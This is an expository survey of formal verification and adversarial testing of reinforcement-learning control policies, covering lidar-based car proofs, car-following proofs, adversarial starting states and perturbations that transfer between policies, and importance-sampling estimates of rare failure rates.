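Sometimes a failed proof points to a real failure of the policy. In 2018, Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The policy had to earn a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. Verisig proved this for every piece of that range except −0.6 to −0.59. The failed proof alone did not establish a violation, but it gave them a place to test. They ran the policy from −0.6 and got a reward of 88, which confirmed that it did not meet the requirement.

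So the F1/10 table shows that a proof can succeed for one training and fail to finish for another. It can't show that a safety result is true for one training and false for another, as the verdicts on the 780 policies did. Even specialists can lose track of which policies have a proof. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) reused four of the dozen policies and called all four "pre-verified", but two of them are DDPG policies whose verification never finished.

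Tools have improved since 2019. Akinwande and colleagues published a solver in September 2026 that tracks how each state depends on earlier ones, information that Verisig partly loses when it has to simplify its polynomials. They still call scalability "the central obstacle".

### The same policies in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues also ran each of the dozen policies on the physical car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. The main difference was that the real hallway had reflective surfaces. When a ray bounces off one, the lidar detects no obstacle in that direction. The team first covered most of these surfaces and made ten runs per policy, then uncovered them and made ten more. A run counted as safe if the car did not touch a wall, which is easier than staying 0.3 m away.

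| Policies | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proved (2 policies) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not proved (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, proved (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not proved (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

With the reflective surfaces covered, about 91% of the runs were safe. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the lidar model is fairly accurate without reflections and that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance". The first conclusion seems right, but the second doesn't follow from these runs, because the policies without a proof were about as safe as those with one. Policies without a proof were safe in 45 of 50 runs (90%), and policies with one were safe in 64 of 70 (91%).

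The policies with a proof still crashed six times in the covered hallway, where the model allows no crashes. The proofs are valid, but they assume that the lidar always measures the true distance, and the real lidar sometimes didn't, even with the surfaces covered.

In the unmodified hallway, the two DDPG policies with a proof were safe in 0 and 2 runs out of 10. The third policy of the same design had no proof and was safe in 8. That difference is hard to attribute to chance, even with so few runs. Anyone choosing the small DDPG policy with the best formal guarantee would have ended up with one that nearly always hit a wall.

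The verification attempts did give some sign of the trouble. Every policy that Verisig could verify in 0.5 cm pieces was safe in 9 of 10 runs in the unmodified hallway. Ivanov and colleagues argue that a policy that needs narrower pieces is more sensitive to its inputs, and so more affected by bad readings. But all the policies verified at 0.5 cm were trained with TD3, while every DDPG policy needed narrower pieces or its verification never finished. The one TD3 policy without a proof also had 9 safe runs, so the training algorithm could explain the whole pattern.

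Deleting five rays around the bend reproduced the crashes in simulation. With those rays missing, the first small DDPG policy was safe in 24% of runs and the first small TD3 policy in 75%. Even though the fault was known, neither algorithm produced a policy that could cope with the missing rays.

### Putting the reflections into the model

Two later studies used the recorded lidar data to narrow this gap. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) trained six new policies and simulated 50,000 runs of each with an ideal lidar, with five rays missing, and with a lidar model learned from the real data. They gave each policy a risk score, which is below zero if at least 90% of its runs keep the required distance.

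All six policies scored below zero with the ideal lidar and above zero with the other two. A policy's rank on the ideal lidar had little relation to its rank on the others. Two of the policies had the same design and algorithm, DDPG, and differed only through chance in training. They scored almost the same on the ideal lidar, −0.0907 and −0.0905, but scored 0.111 and 0.026 with rays missing.

Waite and colleagues included reflections in a proof. They trained one network to predict which rays the real hallway would corrupt, and another to clean up the corrupted scans before they reached the policy. Then they verified the second small TD3 policy together with both networks, over the same 20 cm range of starting positions. The proof succeeded, but it was split into 8,236 pieces that took about three hours each on average, which would add up to 2.8 years if run on one processor. The original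 proof for that policy had taken about 90 hours.

The new proof depends on accurate predictions of the reflections. The network that made them got 87% of whole scans right on its training data, and Waite and colleagues had too few runs to set any aside for testing. They left trials on the physical car to future work.

More recent work with small racing cars has the same kind of problem. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains a network in simulation to estimate which states are safe, then uses the network on a physical car. The paper lists differences between simulation and reality, including the car's controls, the shape of the track and a delay of about 50 milliseconds. The estimate is learned, so it comes without a proof.

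### A proof about the car that many networks can share

About nine tenths of Verisig's computing time went on the car and the lidar, which are the same for every policy. Verisig still had to redo this work for each policy, because the positions the car can reach depend on how the network steers. The toy vehicle with networks A and B shows a way to avoid this repetition.

The vehicle moves 0.05 towards the obstacle whenever the network's output is positive. If it starts at a distance above zero and obeys the rule "drive on only if the distance is greater than 0.05", it never hits the obstacle. At each step, it either stays where it is or moves 0.05 from a distance greater than 0.05, so its distance remains above zero.

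This proof doesn't use any network's weights, so it applies to every network. A single-step check then shows whether a particular network satisfies the rule. Network A drives on only at distances above 0.2, so it passes and is safe for unlimited time. Network B also drives on at distances between 0.0439 and 0.05, so it fails.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) does the same for a car that follows another car in one lane of a highway. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, in this case a proof about moving objects. The neural network controlling the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The car must start with a gap large enough to stop safely even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. An action is safe if the gap will still be large enough when the network chooses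 its next action.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and the network decides once a second. Each car needs 40 m to stop. The rule always allows the rear car to brake. It allows the car to hold its speed for another second only if the gap is more than 20 m, because the car covers 20 m before it can brake. If the car accelerates at 5 m/s² instead, it covers 22.5 m in that second and then needs 62.5 m to stop from 25 m/s. That is 85 m in total, 45 m more than the front car needs, so the gap must be more than 45 m.

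Prebet and colleagues proved that a car that obeys the rule never collides with the car ahead, however long the trip, whereas the F1/10 proofs stop at seven seconds. The proof holds for any reaction time, braking power and car length, within basic limits. KeYmaera X can recheck all the proofs about the car in about three minutes, though people had to write them.

The second part must be redone for each network. A verifier checks whether the network picks a forbidden action at any combination of positions and speeds that meets the starting condition. The rule contains squared speeds, which most network verifiers can't handle, so Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, which can. *Vancomycert* describes an earlier use of this division for airborne collision avoidance, where the unlimited guarantee likewise holds for any network that meets the derived specification. Whether the second part can ever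 be reused after retraining is a separate problem.

### Two networks that failed the check

Prebet and colleagues trained two networks and checked both with NCubeV, which returned every region of inputs where a network broke the rule, along with one example input from each region. The researchers then started simulated runs from these examples, first with a car ahead that drove normally and then with one that made an emergency stop.

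| Network | Counterexample regions | Verification time | Crashes, normal car ahead | Crashes, emergency stop ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14,917 | 3.6 hours | 538 | 3,593 |
| Second | 11,059 | 1.9 hours | 4,852 | 8,713 |

The first network learned in ordinary simulated traffic, where the car ahead rarely brakes hard. When the car ahead braked hard in a separate test, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although braking in time could have prevented the crashes. Prebet and colleagues trained the second network with frequent emergency stops. It completed 1,000 hard-braking runs without a crash, but NCubeV still found 11,059 regions where it broke the rule.

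The table does not show which network is worse, because a region can be large or tiny and the second check covered traffic with up to five cars, while the first covered only two. Breaking the rule does not always cause a crash, because the car ahead may not brake. But thousands of the example inputs did lead to crashes.

The reusable part still helps when a network fails. With the same rule used as a shield, the first network never crashed in the emergency-stop test, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

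The proof about the car depends on its model of the car, just as the F1/10 proofs depended on the lidar. The simulator, highway-env, did not match its written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows the car down. In the simulator's original setting, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s when told to brake. Prebet and colleagues had to change the setting before the rule applied. Even then, the second network's starting points included 221 runs in which the car crashed although it braked as hard as it could, which the proof rules out. They traced these crashes to the simulator's coarse time steps. With finer steps, the impossible crashes disappeared, though the network's own actions still led to a crash in almost all of these cases.

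## Walking robots and Atari: failures that carry over between policies

The starting states that led to violations by seed 0's policy caused few violations in the other four wheeled-robot policies. Other experiments have found that failures carry over much more. In simulated walking robots, a state that makes one policy fall often makes others fall too. In Atari games, tiny changes to the picture that make one policy play badly also hurt policies trained from other seeds, and even those trained with other algorithms.

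### Searching for bad starts without the weights

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, searched for adversarial starting states in 20 trained policies. Fifteen control walking or running robots: Hopper (one leg), HalfCheetah (two legs), Ant (four legs) and Humanoid. The others balance a pendulum, keep cars at a safe distance in a convoy, or fly a helicopter or an F16 jet. The search only runs the policy and observes what happens, without using the network's weights or the simulator's equations.

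The search takes a state from a run that ended safely, shifts each coordinate by at most a small amount ε, and runs the policy from there. If the new run breaks the safety condition, the shifted state is an adversarial starting state. The small ε is meant to keep the states realistic, as if the robot had hit a bump or the jet had hit some turbulence.

Nearly all runs pass, so a plain pass or fail result would not guide the search towards failures. Xiong and colleagues therefore use a safety score that is positive while the safety condition holds. Hopper's height z must stay above 0.8, which gives the score z − 0.8, and its tilt p must stay below 1 radian, which gives 1 − p. Both conditions must hold, so a state's score is the smaller of the two numbers. If either condition were enough, it would be the larger. A run's score is the lowest score of any state in it.

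Suppose Hopper passes through three states with heights 1.2, 1.0 and 0.85 and tilts 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Their scores are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, so the run scores 0.05, the lowest of these. The run was barely safe, and a slightly different start might end in a fall.

Each score requires a simulation of up to 2,000 steps, so the search has to choose its starts carefully. It uses Bayesian optimization, a standard method for minimizing a function that is slow to evaluate. The method fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the scores so far. For any untried start, this model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty. The search then tries the start with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the new score would fall below the lowest one so far, counting zero when it doesn't.

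Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.05. One untried start has a predicted score of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has a predicted score of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected improvement is about 0.00004 for the first and 0.008 for the second, so the method tries the second, even though its predicted score is worse. For each state on a run, Xiong and colleagues tried 10 random shifts and then 30 chosen this way, so a run of 1,000 steps needed 40,000 simulations.

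Bayesian optimization works poorly when there are many coordinates to vary. For Humanoid, which has 44 observations, Xiong and colleagues first searched over all of them and collected safe and unsafe runs. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to tell the two apart, and ranked the observations by how much each one helped. Then they repeated the search on only the top nine. About 2% of the simulations in this second search ended in a fall, compared with 0.38% for random shifts.

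### Random and guided search

The comparison with random shifts used 40,000 random starts per policy. These are nine of the 20 policies, with the percentage of each policy's simulations that ended in a safety violation. SAC (soft actor-critic), A2C (advantage actor-critic) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization, the predecessor of PPO) are other training algorithms.

| Policy | Random shifts (%) | Guided search (%) |
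|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, DDPG | 0.03 | 8.72 |
| F16, PPO | 0.01 | 2.60 |
| Helicopter, DDPG | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.38 | 2.00 |
| Ant, DDPG | 0.42 | 4.43 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 4.40 | 5.88 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.41 | 5.27 |
| Hopper, A2C | 1.29 | 2.18 |
| Hopper, TRPO | 1.71 | 1.97 |

The F16 starts in a steep dive at 491 to 545 feet per second, with its nose pointing 65° to 73° down and the ground about 3,300 to 3,600 feet below. If nothing changed, it would crash in about seven seconds. The policy nearly always pulls out, failing in only about four of 40,000 random starts (0.01%). A tester who ran a thousand simulations would probably have found no failures.

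The guided figures measure how well the search works, not how common the failures are. The search keeps returning to places with low scores, so its 8.72% rate for the pendulum is not an estimate of the share of possible starts that are unsafe. The random figure, 0.03%, is the better estimate of that share.

Guidance helped least where random shifts already did well. At Hopper-TRPO's rate of 1.71%, 40 random tries have a 50% chance of finding at least one fall, compared with 1.2% at the pendulum's rate. But the base rate can't fully explain this, because the number of coordinates and the size of ε were the same for all three Hopper policies, and the gain ranged from almost nothing for TRPO to 13-fold for PPO. Perhaps TRPO's bad starts are scattered in many small pockets, so a near miss doesn't help much in locating a fall, though Xiong and colleagues don't discuss this.

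### One policy's falls and another's

Xiong and colleagues then ran the other policies for the same robot from the adversarial starting states found for one policy. The transfer ratio is the percentage of those states from which the other policy also ends in a violation. They compared policies trained with different algorithms, whereas the wheeled robot's policies differed only in their seeds.

Each of the other Ant policies failed from more than 78% of the states found for Ant-DDPG. How often failures carried over between two Hopper policies depended heavily on the direction. Hopper-A2C failed from 98% of the states found for PPO and 97% of those found for TRPO, but Hopper-PPO failed from only 13% of the states found for A2C and 23% of those found for TRPO. Failures carried over less between HalfCheetah policies, and the states found for HalfCheetah-SAC were mostly harmless to the others.

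The wheeled-robot test, in which Corsi and colleagues used only seed 0's violations, could not have detected one-way transfer like Hopper's.

However, Xiong and colleagues give no transfer ratio for unshifted states. The states found for Hopper-PPO lie within 0.001 of states on PPO's own runs. Another policy may never have been in those postures, and could fall from them even without the shift. Most of the handovers between Lan and colleagues' humanoid policies failed this way, without any perturbation. If A2C also fell from nearly all the unshifted states, its 98% transfer ratio would mostly reflect the handover and be little evidence about whether the two policies share a weakness.

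Unfamiliar postures are less of a worry for Ant, because handovers between Ant policies rarely failed in the same experiment. Those handovers were between PPO policies, so the result may not hold for DDPG, A2C or SAC, but it makes it hard to attribute a ratio of 78% to unfamiliar postures alone.

### How many of the falls were avoidable

Some states may leave no policy able to recover. If a robot is already toppling, for example, every policy will fail from there, so a high transfer ratio would be no surprise. The defence built by Xiong and colleagues can be used to estimate how often the attacks found such states. Their shield combines a learned detector that flags dangerous states with a learned auxiliary policy that then takes over. It kept the system safe in all the attacks on the pendulum, the convoys and the helicopter, in 96.4% of those on the F16, and in 82.6% to 97.9% of those on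 the walking robots.

A state from which the shield saved the robot can't have been hopeless. For Ant-DDPG, the shield succeeded 94.3% of the time, so at most 5.7% of the states were beyond rescue. Each of the other Ant policies failed from more than 78%. Even if they failed from every hopeless state, they also failed from at least 72% of the whole set in cases where the robot could have stayed up. For the states found for Hopper-PPO, the shield succeeded 97.8% of the time and A2C failed from 98%, so at least 95.8% were avoidable failures by A2C. (This assumes that the shield and the other policies faced the same mix of states.)

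Without the shield, Hopper-PPO stayed safe when started from 87% of the states that made A2C fall, so an ordinary policy can survive those states too.

Hopeless states therefore explain only a small part of the transfer. But a survivable state may still be difficult for most ordinary policies, because they have had little practice at getting back to safety, while the auxiliary policy was trained specifically to do that.

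### Changing the pixels

In the Atari experiments, the attacker instead alters the picture that the policy receives, usually at every step, and leaves the game itself unchanged. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) did this to policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The input was the last four pictures, each 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1.

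They used the fast gradient sign method, a single-step version of the gradient attack used on the 780 robot policies. It changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss J, which measures how far the network's output is from the policy's preferred action. The change is ε · sign(∇ₓJ). In many cases, an ε of 0.001 cut the policy's score by half or more. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the picture in such a file erases a change this small.

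Huang and colleagues trained five policies with different initial weights for each combination of game and algorithm (DQN, TRPO and A3C, a relative of A2C). They kept up to three good policies from each group and tested perturbations computed on one policy against the others. Perturbations did the most damage to the policy they were computed on, less to policies trained with the same algorithm from different initial weights, and least to policies trained with a different algorithm. In most games, though, even perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm lowered the score significantly, especially at larger values of ε.

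One version of the attack worked almost as well on other policies as on the one it was designed for. It concentrates the total change on a few pixels instead of changing every pixel slightly. With ε = 0.001, the total is 0.001 × 28,224, or about 28, which is enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In Pong, the most effective change of this size was to draw a fake ball below the real one. As expected, this also works on other policies, since any policy that has learned to follow the ball should be fooled by a second one.

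Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, found that more than 70% of the perturbations made for one DQN network playing Pong also affected a second. But the second network had learned from the same stored experience as the first. Policies from separate training runs learn from different data, so fewer perturbations may transfer between them.

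The games themselves may explain why failures carry over between policies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) looked for high-sensitivity directions, which are patterns of pixel changes that sharply reduce a policy's reward while random changes of the same size do not. She computed a direction from a single picture and added it to every picture in other episodes. The same direction often lowered the reward throughout that game, and in several cases in a different game. Policies trained to resist such attacks shared directions with ordinarily trained policies. Korkmaz concludes that the environments contain features that help a policy choose actions but are easy to disturb. Any policy trained in those environments may come to rely on these features, whatever its random seed.

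### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have also found transfer, but the amount varies widely with the task. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, tested policies that control a robot arm from camera pictures. These policies learned by imitating people, not by reinforcement learning, but the experiment includes a random-noise control and compares policies that differ only in their weights, which many other experiments do not. For each attack, Kalra and colleagues computed one fixed pattern and added it to every picture.

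The tasks were lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can into a bin (Can) and fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square). The table gives success rates in percent for two of the five algorithms, plain behaviour cloning and Diffusion Policy. The first predicts an action directly, and the second refines random noise into a series of actions.

| Policy under attack | Source of the pattern | Lift | Can | Square |
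|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | random noise | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| Diffusion Policy | Diffusion Policy with other weights | 97 | 0 | 12 |
| Diffusion Policy | plain cloning | 100 | 31 | 93 |
| Plain cloning | random noise | 100 | 72 | 64 |
| Plain cloning | plain cloning with other weights | 77 | 2 | 7 |
| Plain cloning | Diffusion Policy | 93 | 1 | 4 |

On Lift, a pattern computed on the Diffusion Policy under attack cut its success to 47%, but a pattern from another Diffusion Policy left it at 97%. On Can, a pattern from another Diffusion Policy stopped it completely. The algorithms and the perturbation size were the same, so the difference must come from the tasks. Kalra and colleagues point out that Lift tolerates larger errors in the arm's movements. On Square, transfer was strongly asymmetric, as it was on Hopper. Patterns from Diffusion Policy ruined plain cloning but were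 barely effective in the other direction.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four variants of Dreamer, a design for agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. They measured loss of score on a scale from 0 (a perfect score) to 1 (no score), averaged over a range of perturbation sizes. On a task in which an arm reaches for a target, perturbations computed on one variant caused an average loss of 0.76 to 0.77 in the other three, while those computed on another variant caused 0.55 to 0.56. Part of that loss is ordinary sensitivity to noise, since random noise alone caused losses of about 0.18 to 0.40 across ten tasks from the same collection.

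*BadWAM* (2026) attacked robot models that predict future images as well as actions. Attacks transferred from another variant were only 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points weaker than direct attacks. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that attacks computed on A2C policies had to strike more often to work on other algorithms, but still reduced rewards considerably.

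The closest match to the wheeled-robot test is an attack on agents that play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. Wang and Liu (2025) trained the agents with PPO in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*. The attack makes up to three changes to the kitchen before play begins, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Every altered kitchen could also occur in normal play.

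The attack chooses changes by using the network's gradients to estimate which objects would make the agent's usual actions least likely. It excludes changes that often occur in the agent's own games. Wang and Liu trained five agents independently and ran each in the 40 kitchens found for the other four. These kitchens did less harm than ones designed for the agent itself, but consistently more than random changes, even when the random changes also excluded the familiar ones. So in this case, adversarial starting states did transfer between policies trained by the same algorithm.

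In some kitchens, random changes lowered scores nearly as much as direct attacks did. In the Cross layout, agents with some additional training averaged 399.5 points in the normal kitchen, 36.1 after random changes and 5.0 after a direct attack. Agents that had practised in altered kitchens averaged 196.3 under attack, which shows that the altered kitchens were still usable.

### Why the wheeled robot's failures stayed put

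No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so the explanations that follow are inferences from separate studies.

The way Xiong and colleagues set ε doesn't seem to explain why failures carried over between policies. They started at 0.001 and ran 1,000 simulations from random shifts for every available policy. If any policy had no failures, they raised ε by 0.0005 and tried again, until every policy failed at least once. If this procedure selected states that are bad for all policies, transfer should be highest where ε was raised most. But Hopper had the highest transfer ratios with ε still at 0.001, and HalfCheetah had the lowest after 38 increases, to 0.02. All five wheeled-robot policies also had violations, so having every policy fail doesn't distinguish the two experiments.

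The number of inputs is a better explanation for Atari. Suppose a network's score for an action is a weighted sum of d inputs, with weights that all have size w but differ in sign. Changing every input by ε in the worst direction moves the score by ε · w · d. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about ε · w · √d. If a second network's weights have the same signs as the first's for a share p of the inputs, the second network's worst-case perturbation moves the first network's score by ε · w · d · (2p − 1), which is (2p − 1) · √d times the effect of random noise.

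If the two networks agree on 55% of the signs, barely more than chance, the transferred perturbation has about 17 times the effect of noise on an Atari policy with 28,224 inputs. On the wheeled robot's policy, which has 17 inputs, it has only 0.4 times the effect of noise. Real networks aren't linear, but the calculation shows how a slight similarity between two networks can be enough for a perturbation to transfer when there are thousands of inputs. It can't explain the results for the walking robots, because Hopper has 15 inputs and Ant has 28, about as many as the wheeled robot.

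For the starting-state experiments, the most plausible difference is the cause of the failures. The wheeled-robot policies all trained among obstacles, and most of the properties concern an obstacle close to the robot, which is a fairly common situation with an easy way out. A policy that fails there probably has an error specific to its own weights, which fits the low collision rates of the other four policies.

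In Overcooked, the counters were empty at the start of every training game, so all five agents had the same gap in their training. Walking robots may also share a gap, since a policy that walks well rarely stumbles and so gets little training in recovery. A gap caused by the training conditions affects every policy trained under them, while one caused by the seed affects only that policy. If this explanation is right, failures should transfer less when training covers more starting states. Running each walking policy from another policy's unshifted states would also help distinguish shared weaknesses from failed handovers.

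A task's tolerance for error also seems to affect how well failures transfer, as Lift and Can suggest. A wheeled robot can often correct one bad turn, while a robot on one leg may fall before it can correct a mistake. But Ant is hard to knock over and its failures still transferred well, so error tolerance can't be the only factor.

### Shared failures and safety proofs

Failures that transfer are useful for testing. A developer with a new Ant policy could run it from the states found for Ant-DDPG and would probably find violations within a few tries. In simulated driving and humanoid tasks, researchers have used the failures of a policy's earlier snapshots to predict where the final policy will fail.

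Passing such a test is only weak evidence that the shielded policy is safe. The shield for Hopper-PPO protected against 97.8% of the attacks on the original policy. But when Xiong and colleagues searched for unsafe states of the shielded policy, they found only 28% fewer than they had for the original.

Failures that transfer between policies do not support reusing a safety proof. A policy that a verifier has proved safe has no violations in the checked set, so it has no failures there to compare with another policy's. Of the two Hopper policies, A2C failed from 98% of the bad states found for PPO, but PPO stayed safe from 87% of the bad states found for A2C. A proof that PPO is safe from those 87% would be correct, even though A2C fails from every one of them.

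## Simulated driving and a humanoid: predicting failures from earlier versions

The guided search on the walking robots relied on a safety score that measured how close each run came to a fall. Many tests return only pass or fail, and a well-trained policy passes nearly all of them, so a search has almost nothing to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by learning from earlier snapshots of the same policy, which failed more often.

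Uesato and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In the first, a policy drives a racing car, and any collision with a wall is a failure. The starting condition is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers. In the second, a policy keeps a humanoid robot standing, and it fails if the robot's head drops below 0.7 m. The starting condition is the robot's pose. They took these poses from successful runs of another policy, so that no pose would make failure unavoidable.

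The experiments covered five policies on each task. With random starts, the median driving policy crashed about once in 1,000 runs, and the median humanoid policy fell about once in 110,000. At that rate, a tester would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the number used to train a humanoid policy (fewer than 300,000).

### Learning from weaker versions

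The method has four steps:

1. During training, record each run's starting condition, how far training had got, how much random noise the algorithm was adding to the actions, and whether the run failed.
2. Discard the beginning of training, when the policy fails very often. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 150,000 driving runs and the last 200,000 humanoid runs.
3. Train a second network, the failure predictor, to estimate the probability of failure from a given start at a given stage of training and level of noise.
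4. Use the predictor to score new starts for the policy under test.

Training produces these runs anyway, so the predictor needs no extra ones.

For driving, the predictor was a small ordinary network. Humanoid failures were so rare that Uesato and colleagues used a predictor that compares a new pose with the 32 most similar recorded poses. The more similar a recorded pose is, the more weight it gets. The predicted failure probability is (b + F) / (2b + T), where T is the total weight of the 32 poses, F is the weight of those that led to a fall, and b is a positive number learned in training. If no recorded pose is similar, F and T are close to zero and the prediction is about 50%. An unfamiliar pose therefore ranks as very risky, so the search tests it.

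### Searching for a failure

To find a failure, the search draws a batch of ordinary starts (1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses), scores them all and runs the policy only from the one with the highest score. If the policy passes, the search draws a new batch. Scoring a start takes very little computation compared with running the simulator.

The table shows the median expected number of runs until the first failure across the five policies. Replay means running the policy again from starts where it failed during training, most recent first.

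| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replay of training failures | – | 10,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

The median reduction compared with random starts was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. In the humanoid task, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Even a perfect search has to make one run, so the largest possible reduction equals the number of runs that random testing needs. For the driving policies, that limit was about 1,000-fold. Part of the difference between the 198-fold and 3,100-fold reductions therefore comes from how rare the humanoid's failures were.

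For each humanoid training run, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor to choose the most reliable snapshot of the policy, which was not always the final one, and then searched for that snapshot's failures. The predictor may therefore have learned from later versions as well as earlier ones.

### From risky starts to a failure rate

A search that favours dangerous starts finds failures quickly, but its runs fail far more often than ordinary runs do. Suppose a policy fails in 1 of 100,000 ordinary runs, and the predictor marks one start in 1,000 as risky. Runs from risky starts fail 0.8% of the time and account for 80% of all failures (0.001 × 0.008 = 0.000008). Runs from the other starts fail about once in 500,000. Finding the first failure takes an average of 100,000 runs with random testing, but only 125 (1/0.008) when every run begins from a risky start.

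Now suppose a tester makes 10,000 runs, half from risky starts and half from the others. About 40 runs fail, which is 0.4%, or 400 times the true rate. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each failure a weight:

P̂ = (1/n) · Σ W_t · C_t, where W_t = p(x_t) / q(x_t)

Here P̂ is the estimated failure rate, n is the number of runs, and C_t is 1 if run t fails and 0 if it doesn't. The weight W_t is p(x_t)/q(x_t), where p(x_t) is the probability of the start x_t in ordinary use and q(x_t) is its probability in the test. Risky starts make up 0.1% of ordinary starts and 50% of this test, so each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Each of the others has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2.

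The 40 failures from risky starts add 40 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.000008 to the estimate. The 5,000 other runs produce 0.01 failures on average, which adds 0.01 × 2 / 10,000 = 0.000002. The sum is 0.00001, the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

That is only an average over many such tests. In about 99% of them, none of the other starts leads to a failure, and the estimate is about 20% too low. In most of the remaining tests, a single failure with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 21 times the true rate.

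Uesato and colleagues used a finer version that has no fixed groups. Their program draws an ordinary start x and keeps it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted failure probability. If it rejects x, it draws again. A start with a predicted failure probability of 1% appears in the test 10 times as often as an equally common start with 0.01%. They proved that the square root gives the smallest variance if the predictor is exact and chance also affects the outcome from a given start.

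This method needed 750 driving runs to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% probability, compared with 11,000 for random testing. On the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. These reductions, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because estimating the rate requires failures from every region that contributes much to the total.

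### When the predictor misses a region

Suppose the predictor in the example is worse, and its risky group contains only 20% of the failures. The tester sees about 10 failures in 10,000 runs. In 96% of such tests, all the failures come from risky starts, and the estimate is about 2 in a million, a fifth of the true rate. Repeating the test would usually give a similar answer, so the tester would have little reason to doubt it. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that importance sampling can underestimate a failure rate in this way without anyone noticing.

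Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates because they had also measured the true failure rates with 5 million random driving runs and 20 million random humanoid runs, which is enough testing to make the predictor unnecessary.

A partial safeguard is to draw a fixed share ε of the test from ordinary starts. Every start then remains possible, and q(x) is at least ε · p(x), so no weight can exceed 1/ε. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to calculate a high-confidence limit on the failure probability over a set of starting states. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) does something similar for a policy that controls the Go2, a four-legged robot, and fails about once in 2,800 runs. At that rate, 50 ordinary trials have less than a 2% chance of producing a failure.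 Even with the mixture, a short test can miss a dangerous region. The half-and-half test above kept every weight below 2 and still usually gave an estimate five times too low.

### Choosing the most reliable policy

Uesato and colleagues also used these estimates to choose among 50 snapshots of a humanoid policy. With random testing, 36 of the 50 had not failed by the end of the evaluation, so the tester could only pick one of them by chance. The snapshot chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so taking the last snapshot would have been a poor strategy.

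Ordinary tests can make the less safe policy look safer. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) compared two policies for following another car on a highway, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. Neither collided in 10 hours of ordinary tests, and the results suggested that the imitation policy was safer. The researchers then trained an adversarial agent to drive the car in front, limiting its speed and braking to keep its driving plausible.

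In 50,000 episodes against each policy, the adversary caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation policy and 16 with the other policy. The imitation policy kept accelerating whenever the gap was longer than two seconds, even if the car in front was braking. The other policy crashed only in tests where the front car could go faster than it had in that policy's training. The counts are a good reason to prefer the other policy, but without importance weights they don't show how often either would crash in normal traffic.

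### Why a ranking can outlast a map

Failures of old snapshots help to find failures of a new one, even though the places where a policy fails can change quickly during training. In Jumping World, the worst part of the grid moved almost from one corner to the other within 60 updates. But the predictor only has to rank starts roughly by risk, while a heat map shows exactly where one snapshot fails.

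Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which the failure probability is g(x) · h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of the start and h(θ) depends only on the snapshot. If training makes h a thousand times smaller, failures become a thousand times rarer, but the starts keep the same ranking by failure probability, which is all the search uses. Importance sampling isn't affected either, because multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves the test distribution q unchanged. Real policies don't follow this formula exactly, so the ranking can change somewhat between snapshots.

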